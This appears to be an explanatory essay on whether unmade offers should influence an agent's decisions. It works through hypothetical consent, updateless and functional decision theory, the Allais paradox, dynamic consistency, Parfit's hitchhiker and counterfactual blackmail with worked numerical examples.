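# Should a trade that was never offered affect what an agent chooses?

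## What is a trade that was never offered, and why might it matter?

A trade that was never offered is a bargain that two parties could have struck but nobody proposed. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would sell it for $100, but nobody offers. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Dworkin argues that no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have agreed on Monday. There may still be good reasons for a bargain that people would have accepted, but in his view the imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

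Dworkin was writing about fairness, in criticism of John Rawls. Rawls had defended two principles of justice on the ground that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would choose them, and Dworkin asked what such a hypothetical choice could justify imposing on people who never made it. The owner of the painting might instead ask whether the sale that nobody proposed on Monday should affect what he does on Wednesday, if no court is involved and he only wants to do well by his own standards. Most owners would ignore that sale, but it is harder to ignore if the buyer stayed away because of something about the owner himself.

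Decision theorists, game theorists and philosophers of contract have each worked on parts of this question, mostly under other names.

### Why an offer can be missing

Sometimes the other party withholds an offer because of the answer it expects, or because of what the agent would do after accepting. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is a very good judge of character and wants somebody with too much integrity to steal, even if he thinks he could get away with it. An applicant who would steal if left alone in the warehouse is not offered the job for that reason, even though he is never left alone there.

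In other cases the bargain would have been attractive beforehand, but events settled the matter before anyone proposed it. Dworkin's examples include the painting and a ticket on a longshot. Before the race, the ticket holder might gladly sell it for twice what he paid, but he would be foolish to sell at that price when the horse is about to win. Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what the person knows at the time, from his actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Selling the ticket early was in the holder's antecedent interest but against his actual interest. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, describes an extreme version, in which an agent could have struck the bargain only before it existed, and compares such bargains to insurance that arrives too late.

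Dworkin does allow that hypothetical consent can count. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion because the man would agree to it if he were awake. The doctor relies on what the man would say at the time of the decision, in the same circumstances. The owner would have agreed on Monday, but somebody wants to hold him to that answer on Wednesday, when he knows more.

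An offer can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a dealer who would have paid a good price for the painting missed her train. An owner with different habits would have lost the same sale.

These cases can overlap, because an offer may be withheld for one reason and then become out of date for another. Suppose Monday's buyer made no offer because the owner was known for refusing low bids and the buyer expected a refusal. Tuesday's news then made that offer out of date as well. Counterfactual mugging combines the two cases in a similar way. In this thought experiment, a coin toss rules out a reward that only an agent willing to pay would have received. A rough test of the agent's role is to imagine a different answer while keeping everything else the same. If the offer would then have been made, the agent's answer was the reason it wasn't.

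### Judging acts and judging policies

Decision theorists usually compare options by their expected utility. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act will lead to that outcome:

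EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, if the agent does the act) × U(outcome)

Dworkin gives no figures for the painting, but invented ones can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the owner cares only about money and thinks on Monday that the painting has a one in fifty chance of being worth $2,500 and is otherwise worthless. Keeping it has an expected utility of $2,500 ÷ 50 = $50. Selling it would bring $100, so he would sell.

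The one chance in fifty is part of his prior, the probabilities he assigns before he makes the observation. Updating means revising those probabilities based on what he observes. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those that conflict with the facts. Tuesday's news rules out every world in which the painting is worthless. Keeping it is now worth $2,500, so he no longer wants to sell it for $100.

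In both calculations the owner evaluates a single act. He could instead evaluate a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation he might face, including those that never arise. Act-level choice means choosing the best act given everything observed so far, while policy-level choice means choosing the best policy from an earlier point of view and then following it.

Policy-level choice lets the owner use what he learns after Monday. The best policy he could choose on Monday is to sell for $100 while the value is unknown and to refuse once he learns that the painting is valuable. Act-level choice leads to the same behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the two methods often coincide in this way.

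They differ for the security guard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the job pays $500, the goods are worth $2,000 to a thief, an unwatched thief escapes punishment, and the applicant cares only about money.

| Situation | Available acts | Honest policy | Opportunist policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work, with a supervisor watching | leave the goods, or steal | leave | leave |
| At work, alone | leave the goods, or steal | leave | steal |
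| Result if the interviewer judges correctly | | job, $500 | no job, $0 |

If the applicant has somehow got the job and is alone with the goods, stealing leaves him with $2,500 and honesty with $500, so act-level choice favours stealing. Before the interview, however, the honest policy is worth $500 and the opportunist policy is worth nothing, because an applicant who has it never gets the job.

The result depends on how well the interviewer detects opportunists. If she accepts every honest applicant and detects nine opportunists in ten, the opportunist policy has an expected utility of 0.1 × $2,500 = $250, half that of honesty. If she detects only five in ten, the figure rises to $1,250, and policy-level choice favours stealing too. Policy-level choice therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct, but it does require the applicant to consider how his policy affects whether he gets the offer.

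Soares and Fallenstein think this settles which method is better. They argue that an agent that selects policies can always behave as if it were choosing the best act given its observations, whereas an agent that chooses act by act cannot always imitate the best policy. Where the two differ, the policy-selecting agent does better as judged from the earlier point of view. The guard who is already alone with the goods can reply that he no longer occupies that point of view, and that honesty now costs him $2,000.

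### Replies to offers that nobody makes

Game theorists routinely specify how a player would answer offers that nobody makes. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) defines a player's strategy as a choice of action after every sequence of earlier moves that leads to her turn. In the book's version of the ultimatum game, two players have two indivisible units of a good to divide. Player 1 proposes one of the three possible divisions, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Player 2 hears only one proposal, but her strategy must contain a reply to each of the three, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible strategies.

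How player 2 would reply to a proposal can affect what she gets even if player 1 never makes it. If she would accept any split, player 1 does best to claim both units, but if she would refuse only that split, player 1 does best to propose one unit each. She then gets one more unit because she would have refused a proposal that player 1 never made.

Player 2 might do better still by planning to reject the even split and hold out for both units. Osborne and Rubinstein show that this plan is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only her own. Player 1 offers both units, since he gets nothing whatever he proposes. But they do not regard the threat as credible, because if player 1 did propose the even split, player 2 would rather have one unit than none. Their stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each reply to be optimal at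 the point where the player would have to give it, even if the game never reaches that point. Player 2 can therefore plan to refuse a division that leaves her with nothing, since she gets nothing either way, but not the even split. Standard game theory thus allows unmade offers to affect what players choose, provided that the planned replies would be optimal if the offers were made.

There is some dispute about what these unused replies are. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the conventional interpretation of a strategy is inconsistent with how game theorists use it. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook illustrates the difficulty with the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. If a player plans to stop at her first move, her strategy must still, by definition, specify an action for each later move,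 although her plan rules those moves out. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading these extra actions as the other player's beliefs about what she would do. A missing offer is similar. The party who might have made it acts on a belief about how the agent would answer, and the agent may never get the chance to confirm or correct that belief.

### Predictors and three decision theories

A predictor, such as the interviewer, is a party that forecasts what an agent would do and acts on the forecast. Many thought experiments use an idealised predictor called Omega, whose forecasts are perfect or nearly so, but the arguments do not depend on perfect accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein mention programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings and can forecast with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

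Cases with predictors reveal a disagreement about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility. An agent that follows evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that it does the act, so it treats its own act as evidence about the rest of the world. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The causal agent defects, because its act has no influence on the copy and it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. The evidential agent cooperates, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates too.

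Both theories are updateful, meaning that an agent that follows either one conditions on its observations before it evaluates its acts. With the payoffs above, such an agent steals when it is alone in the warehouse. Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead picks the policy with the highest expected utility on the prior, without first conditioning on observations.

UDT goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai posted in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Dai pictures the agent as a program that receives an input, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The agent considers how the worlds it cares about would run if it returned one output rather than another. A predictor is another program that takes the agent's code and an input the agent may never receive, and forecasts the agent's output. The agent never sets the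 probability of the worlds it has not observed to zero.

The 2009 version chose an output for one input at a time. In February 2010 Dai followed it with *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, which moved the choice to the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a possible course of events, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping before any input arrives, and afterwards only looks up what that mapping prescribes. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an encyclopedia entry, credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. The idea of choosing whole policies is older, and Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994.

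### Where to count from

Whether a missing trade was a loss depends on the baseline, the state of affairs to which one compares a proposal. Selling the painting for $100 is a gain of $50 if the baseline is Monday, when it was worth $50 to its owner in expectation, but a loss of $2,400 if the baseline is Tuesday, when it was worth $2,500.

Bargaining theorists use a related notion called the disagreement point, which is the set of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. In the ultimatum game, each player's disagreement payoff is zero. The gains from trade are what each party gets from an agreement beyond its disagreement payoff. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule for dividing these gains, takes the disagreement point as given.

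Before an agent that notices a missing offer can say whether the absence matters, it has to work out whether its own answer kept the offer away, how early a point of view it should judge from, and which baseline makes the missing trade a loss. When, if ever, should the result change what the agent does now?

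## When can an agent ignore the offers it did not get?

An agent can ignore the offers it did not get if it ranks its options by expected utility and if nothing in its actual situation depends on what it would do in a different one. The best policy then consists of the best act in each situation, so choosing one act at a time leads to the same acts as choosing a whole policy. For example, the owner of the painting can ignore the offer the dealer would have made if she had not missed her train.

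### Why the missing offers drop out

Suppose the painting is worth $50 to its owner. A dealer is travelling by train to offer $120 for it, and the train will arrive on time with probability 0.6. If the train is late, the dealer will go home and a neighbour will offer $60 instead. The owner's policy must include a response to each offer.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 0.6 × $120 + 0.4 × $60 = $96 |
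| Accept only the dealer's | 0.6 × $120 + 0.4 × $50 = $92 |
| Accept only the neighbour's | 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $60 = $54 |
| Refuse both | $50 |

The train is late. Under the best policy, the owner accepts the neighbour's $60, and comparing $60 with $50 leads to the same choice. Now suppose that the dealer would have offered $1,000. The two best policies are then worth $624 and $620, still $4 apart. The owner has missed out on more, but the larger offer adds the same amount to both policies, so it doesn't change his answer to the neighbour.

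The same reasoning works for any number of situations. Let P(s) be the prior probability of situation s, and let U(s, a) be the expected utility of doing act a there. Then

EU(policy) = Σ P(s) × U(s, the act the policy prescribes in s)

Each prescribed act appears in only one term of the sum, so the agent gets the largest total by choosing the act with the highest U(s, a) in each situation. An agent that has already observed s compares the same numbers without the factor P(s), which does not change the ranking as long as P(s) is above zero.

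This derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The agent values a policy by adding up its payoffs in the different situations, weighted by their probabilities.
- The probability of each situation is the same whatever policy the agent has.
- The payoff in a situation depends on what the agent does there, and not on what it would do elsewhere.
- The agent keeps the same utilities after an observation, and revises its probabilities by conditioning on what it has observed.

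The security guard's case violates the assumption about probabilities, because his chance of ever being alone in the warehouse depends on what he would do there. In counterfactual mugging, the assumption about payoffs fails because the reward after one result of the coin toss depends on what the agent would do after the other.

The last assumption fails when tastes change. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito retells an example by the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but would rather never start than become an addict. Once he has started, he will prefer to continue. A naive agent starts, expecting to stop, and ends up addicted. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts. A resolute agent starts and then stops because that was the plan, although by then he would rather continue.

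Even when all four assumptions hold, the agent may learn something from the absence of an offer. If five dealers have seen the painting and none has bid, the owner has evidence about its value. He should use that evidence to estimate what keeping the painting is worth, but he still has no reason to consider how he would have answered the bids.

### When the prize on an unreached branch matters

Many people have preferences that violate the assumption about adding up payoffs. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In his first problem, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. People most often take the certain million in the first problem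 and the chance of $5 million in the second.

Lotito describes how Howard Raiffa turned these choices into a two-stage decision. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one ball. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. A white ball leads to a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8:55 the agent announces what it would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 it draws the ball, and at 9:05 it chooses if the ball is white.

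If the orange prize is $1 million, the announcement at 8:55 is a choice between the options in Allais's problem with the certain million. If the orange prize is nothing, it is a choice between those in his other problem. The chance of drawing a white ball and then winning $5 million is 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, as in the original gambles.

An agent that maximises expected utility compares

0.89 × U(orange prize) + 0.11 × U($1 million)

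with

0.89 × U(orange prize) + 0.11 × [10/11 × U($5 million) + 1/11 × U($0)].

The orange prize contributes the same amount to both options, so the agent can ignore it when comparing them. If we set U($0) at 0 and U($5 million) at 1, the agent takes the certain million whenever U($1 million) is above 10/11. It makes the same choice at 8:55 and at 9:05, whatever the orange ball would have paid.

People with the common Allais preferences plan differently. They announce the certain million if orange pays $1 million, and the gamble if orange pays nothing. By 9:05 the orange prize can no longer be won, and the remaining options are the same in both versions. Suppose someone with these preferences would take the certain million in a direct choice between those two options. What he chooses at 9:05 then depends on which kind of agent he is.

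| Agent | Orange would have paid $1 million | Orange would have paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans and takes the certain million | plans the gamble, takes the certain million |
| Sophisticated | plans and takes the certain million | plans and takes the certain million |
| Resolute | plans and takes the certain million | plans and takes the gamble |

Someone who would take the gamble in a direct choice has the same problem in the other version, where he would plan to take the certain million.

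Lotito shows that anyone who makes the common choices must give up at least one of three conditions. The naive agent violates dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to choose later what it planned earlier. The resolute agent violates consequentialism, which in this literature means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. The sophisticated agent violates reduction, which requires an agent to treat a gamble in stages like a single gamble with the same final probabilities. It prefers the 10% chance of $5 million when it faces Allais's problem in one step, but takes the certain million when the problem comes in two.

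Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed, is a form of policy-level choice. So policy-level and act-level choice can differ even when there is no predictor and the urn does not depend on what the agent would do.

Dislike of unknown probabilities creates a similar conflict. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are green or blue in an unknown mix. An agent chooses whether to receive $10 million if a red ball is drawn or if a green one is, and a blue ball pays the same under either choice. Many people prefer red if blue pays nothing and green if blue also pays $10 million. Once they learn that the ball is not blue, the same two bets remain in both versions. Economists usually conclude that these people must give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Hill replies that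 dynamic consistency should apply to the contingencies the agent has in mind when it plans, which may differ from the events in the economist's model. He finds that, under this definition, the two conditions are compatible with preferences that violate expected utility.

### Does a risk that has passed still count?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended people who keep to their plans in such cases. On his account, an agent that draws a white ball has already borne the 89% risk. The agent has consumed that risk, and what it has consumed may still affect what it wants next. At 9:05 the agent therefore compares the same complete gambles as at 8:55, including the orange prize, and chooses as it planned.

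Wakker (1997) retells Machina's best-known illustration in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she thinks tossing a coin is fairer than choosing. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, and he asks for another toss. His mother gives Abigail the treat anyway, because it still matters to her that Benjamin would have won had the coin landed the other way.

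Hammond takes the opposite view. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he derived the main axioms of expected utility theory from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he restates the argument in terms of regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, not over bad luck. In an example he borrows from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems small beside the price of the car. He then realises that he would not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car.

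Hammond's central premise is that an agent who reaches a point in a decision tree in effect faces a fresh tree that starts there. Suppose the agent will get to choose between lotteries A and B with probability p, and will otherwise receive Q. If it prefers A to B in a fresh choice, it takes A when it gets there. Viewed from the start, its behaviour gives it A with probability p and Q otherwise, when it could have had B in place of A. To avoid consequences it would regret from that initial point of view, it must also prefer the combination with A. The requirement that this hold for every Q and every p above zero is the independence axiom, which the common Allais choices violate. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret in all finite decision trees only if its preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy both independence and a similar condition for events of unknown probability.

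Machina rejects the premise about fresh trees, so the theorem does not refute him. But it shows that anyone who wants to keep both the Allais preferences and the original plan must let a branch that can no longer occur influence the choice. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the branch matters to the agent. The mother has a good reason, since she cares about fairness, and a toss that Benjamin lost was fair to him. It is harder to see why someone who cares only about money should consider, at 9:05, what the orange ball would have paid.

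A defender of Hammond can accommodate the mother's preference by describing the outcomes more fully, so that giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different consequence from giving it to her without one. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, attributes to Hammond the view that consequences should include everything the decision maker cares about. In Perea's example, someone walks out of a heated discussion with a friend, Barbara, and must decide whether to slam the door. He would slam it if he believed that Barbara would have shouted at him had he stayed. His preference violates consequentialism if consequences include only the actions people actually take, but not if they also include what Barbara would have done.

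Bradley and Stefánsson formalise this approach by extending Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that an agent can value counterfactual prospects. They show that someone with Allais preferences may still be maximising desirability. Strzalecki (2026) also formalises it, defining preferences over both the outcome that followed from the agent's decision and all the outcomes that would have followed from the alternatives, and shows that expected utility on this larger domain satisfies the usual von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

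With the richer descriptions, the agent adds up payoffs as the irrelevance result assumes, but a different assumption fails, because its payoff in one situation can depend on what would have happened in another. An owner who bitterly regrets missing the dealer can therefore count that regret when he decides whether to sell to the neighbour. An owner who feels no regret and cares only about money has no such reason to consider the missed $120. The richer descriptions also weaken the theory, because if any difference between histories can make two outcomes different, consequentialism no longer rules out the Allais choices or much else.

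### Choices the agent would have made elsewhere

Machina's agent includes the unreached branch in its calculation, so it has to decide what outcome to use for that branch. This is easy when the branch holds a fixed prize, like the orange ball, but the agent might have had a choice to make there instead. Wakker argues that such choices matter too, and gives an example in which an offer on a branch the agent never reaches can reverse its decision.

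A fair coin decides which set of options the agent gets. After heads, it can choose a 50% chance of $112, a 50% chance of $100, or $40 for certain. After tails, it can choose only the 50% chance of $100 or the $40. Wakker values each plan with rank-dependent utility, a formula that gives extra weight to certainty. He uses numbers that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from people's choices.

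| Choice after heads | With a half chance of $100 after tails | With $40 for certain after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Half chance of $112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Half chance of $100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| $40 for certain | 23.9 | 25.7 |

Suppose the coin has landed heads and the $112 gamble is not available. If the agent would have been offered only the half chance of $100 after tails, the best plan is to take the half chance after heads too, because that plan has a value of 24.2, compared with 23.9 for taking $40 after heads. If the agent would also have been offered $40 for certain after tails, the best plan is to take $40 either way, because that guarantees the money. An offer the agent could have received only after tails has therefore changed its choice after heads. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice after heads in both cases.

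With the $112 gamble available again, the best plan is to take it after heads and the half chance of $100 after tails, for a value of 26.0. To find how the agent ranks the other two options after heads, economists usually use a method that Wakker calls committed updating, which holds the planned choice after tails fixed. This ranks the half chance of $100 above the certain $40, by 24.2 to 23.9. Wakker proposes strategic updating, which pairs each option with the best choice the agent could have made after tails. This ranks the certain $40 higher, by 25.7 to 24.2.

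Wakker argues for strategic updating on the grounds that an option's value should not depend on which other options are offered with it, a principle he calls menu independence. Under committed updating, the agent values the certain $40 after heads at 23.9 only because the $112 gamble made it plan to gamble after tails. If the third option had instead gone better with a certain $40 after tails, the agent would have valued the same $40 after heads at 25.7. Menu independence is related to a condition in bargaining theory, the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

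Wakker accepts committed updating when the agent really would have made the choice that is held fixed. Suppose an agent expects the $112 gamble and finds after heads that it is unavailable. After tails, the agent would still have expected the gamble, and so would have taken it. The mother's case also qualifies, because she announced before the toss that Benjamin would get the treat if he won. Wakker attributes her preference to fairness and to that commitment, not to her attitude to risk.

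Wakker admits that strategic updating has an awkward consequence. Suppose that an agent is indifferent between two prizes but prefers an even chance of each to having either for certain. A coin lands heads and the agent takes one prize, which it values as highly as the even chance because it would have taken the other prize after tails. Readers may object that this is an empty promise about an event that the agent knows did not occur. Wakker replies that readers who object are already assuming consequentialism, and that anyone who accepts resolute choice must accept that such plans matter. He adds that readers who find this unacceptable may treat his paper as an argument against resolute choice. That seems the better reading for an agent that cares only about money, since the example gives it no reason to care what it would have done after tails.

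There is also the practical problem that a resolute agent with such preferences would have to remember every risk it has ever faced. Machina suggests that it may ignore events from long ago if their influence has faded. Border and Segal (1994) prove in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that if preferences are smooth and dynamically consistent in Machina's sense, they come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low enough probability. Almost anyone's present circumstances were once very improbable, so the unreached branches should eventually stop mattering much. But Border and Segal hold the outcome of the unreached branch fixed. Wakker constructs a case in which the agent could have chosen there too, and strategic updating keeps its preferences away from expected utility however improbable its situation was.

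### A trade that looks good in every state

If an agent holds the unreached branch fixed, other people can also lead it into a trade it ranked last at the outset. *The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents* (Halevy, 2004) gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob, and two possible states of the world. A contract specifies outcome a or outcome b for each state. Before either learns anything, Alice and Bob rank the contracts as follows.

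| Contract | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| a in both states | worst | best |
| b in both states | middle | middle |
| a in one state and b in the other | best | worst |

Alice and Bob start with a contract that gives them b in both states, and there is no other contract they would both prefer. Economists have proved that expected utility maximisers in this position will not trade just because one of them receives private information. But suppose Alice learns the state, Bob does not, and they can exchange their contract for one that gives them a in both states.

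Alice uses committed updating. In state 1 she compares outcome a with outcome b, assuming in both cases that she would have got b in state 2. The exchange therefore looks to her like a move to the mixed contract, which she ranks highest. In state 2 she reasons the same way about state 1. She agrees to the exchange in either state, and Bob, who has learned nothing, gladly accepts. Alice ends up with the contract she ranked last. This depends on Bob not knowing the state. If he had learned it too and used the same method, he would also have seen the exchange as a move to the mixed contract, which he ranks last, and would have refused.

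Alice leaves out of her calculation that she would have agreed to the exchange in the other state too. If she compared whole policies, she would see that agreeing in both states gives her the worst contract, while agreeing in neither leaves her with the middle one. She would do best to agree in only one state, but Bob would turn down an exchange that he knew would take effect in only one.

Halevy identifies the condition that Alice's preferences lack and calls it conditional decomposability. It requires that if an exchange looks better than the existing contract in each of several separate events, it also looks better when the agent knows only that one of them has occurred. Together with dynamic consistency, this condition rules out such trades, and if either is missing, Halevy can construct a case in which they occur. Expected utility maximisers satisfy the condition because they add up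 gains across states, so an exchange that brings a gain in each state also brings a gain overall.

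## How does the answer you would give affect which offers you get?

An agent's answer affects which offers it gets if the people who might make them can forecast that answer, as the security guard's interviewer does. To compare policies in such a case, the agent needs the probability of each situation given the policy:

EU(policy) = Σ P(s | policy) × U(s, the act the policy prescribes in s)

The formula behind the irrelevance result used P(s), while this one uses P(s | policy). An act can now change the probabilities of situations as well as the payoffs, so the best policy can include an act that lowers the payoff in one situation if it makes a good situation more likely.

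*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the agent's way of deciding is an input to the predictor's decision, so their actions are correlated even if they decide in quite different ways. The paper points out that players in ordinary game theory commonly model each other too.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a great reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. Whenever he lies, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. She doesn't believe him, so he spends the night in the desert.

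Deciding to keep his promise would get the man home, but Parfit argues that he cannot decide this, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He knows that he never acts against his own interests, so he knows that he would break the promise.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveller will die if the driver leaves him, and he counts dying as a loss of $1,000,000. The driver wants him to pay $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and cannot force him to do so, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

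Let L be the value of the rescue, c the fare and q the probability that the driver predicts correctly, whether the traveller would pay or not. If we count being left behind as zero, the two policies are worth

EU(pay) = q × (L − c)

EU(refuse) = (1 − q) × L

With these figures, paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying is the better policy whenever q(L − c) is greater than (1 − q)L, which rearranges to

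q > L / (2L − c)

For a fare of $1,000 the threshold is about 0.50025, so the driver's predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. They need to be more accurate if the fare is higher.

| Fare | Accuracy above which paying is the better policy |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.50025 |
| $100,000 | 0.526 |
| $500,000 | 0.667 |
| $900,000 | 0.909 |

Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the same point without the formula. Even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, the traveller has a reason to pay as long as the improvement in his chance of survival is worth more than $1,000 to him.

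Once he is in the city, act-level choice favours refusing, because paying would cost him $1,000 and refusing cannot put him back in the desert. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore keeps the money. An agent that follows evidential decision theory does too, because it already knows it has arrived, so paying would give it no evidence of a better outcome. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

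### Does a good policy make the payment rational?

Parfit was discussing the self-interest theory, on which each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. Someone who accepts this theory has good reason to make himself trustworthy if he can. But Parfit held that keeping the promise would still be irrational on this theory, and he did not conclude that the traveller should pay.

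Parfit supports the distinction with another example, in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats are now useless, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is not. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and concludes that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire.

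Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that the agent should pay. In their functional decision theory, which is closely related to UDT, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The driver's forecast depends on that output, so the agent pays. They point out that followers of causal and evidential decision theory would gladly bind themselves in advance to pay if they could. If it is rational to bind oneself, they argue, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. They find it strange to accept a theory that implies its followers should stop using it.

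Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the hitchhiker to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 behind. Leaving the $1,000 plays the same role as paying the fare. Yet most people think it rational to take both boxes, while many think the hitchhiker should pay. They suggest that people judge the cases differently because the desert is more vivid, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life.

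Defenders of causal decision theory often reply that such predictors reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one could build a case to reward any rule, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But the predictor with the boxes responds only to what she expects the agent to do, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by being predictably willing to leave the $1,000.

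The robbery does differ from the rescue in one respect. The robber gives up because the man is visibly out of his mind, so a good enough actor might have got the same result. The driver predicts whether the traveller will actually pay, so a traveller she can read cannot get the ride while planning to keep the money. That is a strong reason to be someone who will pay, but it does not refute Parfit's claim that paying is a loss for a man who has already arrived and cares only about himself.

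### Proposals that the right answer keeps away

A policy can also prevent unwelcome proposals. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, he can demand $100 million from the agent, and only payment within a day will stop the crash. He is very risk-averse, so he deploys the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

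When the demand arrives, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. An agent that chooses act by act therefore pays, and the researcher, who foresees this, deploys the virus. The researcher also foresees when an agent has a policy of refusing, so that agent never receives the demand and loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein call the case counterfactual blackmail. The calculation is the same whether the demand is called a threat or an offer, and how to tell the two apart is a separate problem.

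The case for refusing is weaker if the researcher makes mistakes. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability q and targets all and only the agents he expects to pay. An agent that pays loses $100q million on average, while one that refuses loses $150(1 − q) million. Refusing is better only if q is above 0.6, a much higher threshold than in the desert, because an agent that is targeted anyway loses $50 million more by refusing than by paying.

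The researcher has his own reason to predict the agent accurately. He gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't, so even a researcher indifferent to risk would need to be more than 60% confident of payment for the gamble to be worth taking.

Soares and Fallenstein then change the timing in their retro-blackmail problem. The researcher copies the agent's original source code, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself, and then the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. An agent that follows causal decision theory leaves itself as it is. It reasons that nothing it does now can change the copy, and that if the virus is coming anyway, it should stay able to pay. Depending on how one draws the causal relationships, it might even spend $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse, because being able to pay saves it $50 million.

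But the researcher is using the copy to forecast whether the agent will rewrite itself. An agent that recognises this expects the copy to reach the same conclusion. The agent rewrites itself to refuse, the researcher foresees this, and he never deploys the virus. So the forecast can depend on the agent's decision even though the researcher gathered all his evidence beforehand.

### Replies to a low offer

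In the ultimatum game, too, the offer depends on how the responder would answer. A responder who would accept anything encourages the proposer to make the worst offer. In the version in *The Ultimatum Game*, where the players divide $100 in whole dollars, that offer is $1.

With $10 to divide, a responder could instead accept $5 or more and refuse anything less. A proposer who knows this does best by offering $5. But if she offers $4, by mistake or because she has a different idea of what is fair, both get nothing.

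*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on LessWrong, recommends a more forgiving policy. The responder accepts a low offer with a probability just small enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If he accepts with probability 5/6, she gets $5 on average, the same as from a fair offer, so he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. For a low offer of x dollars, the limit is 5/(10 − x).

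The table uses acceptance probabilities a little below these limits.

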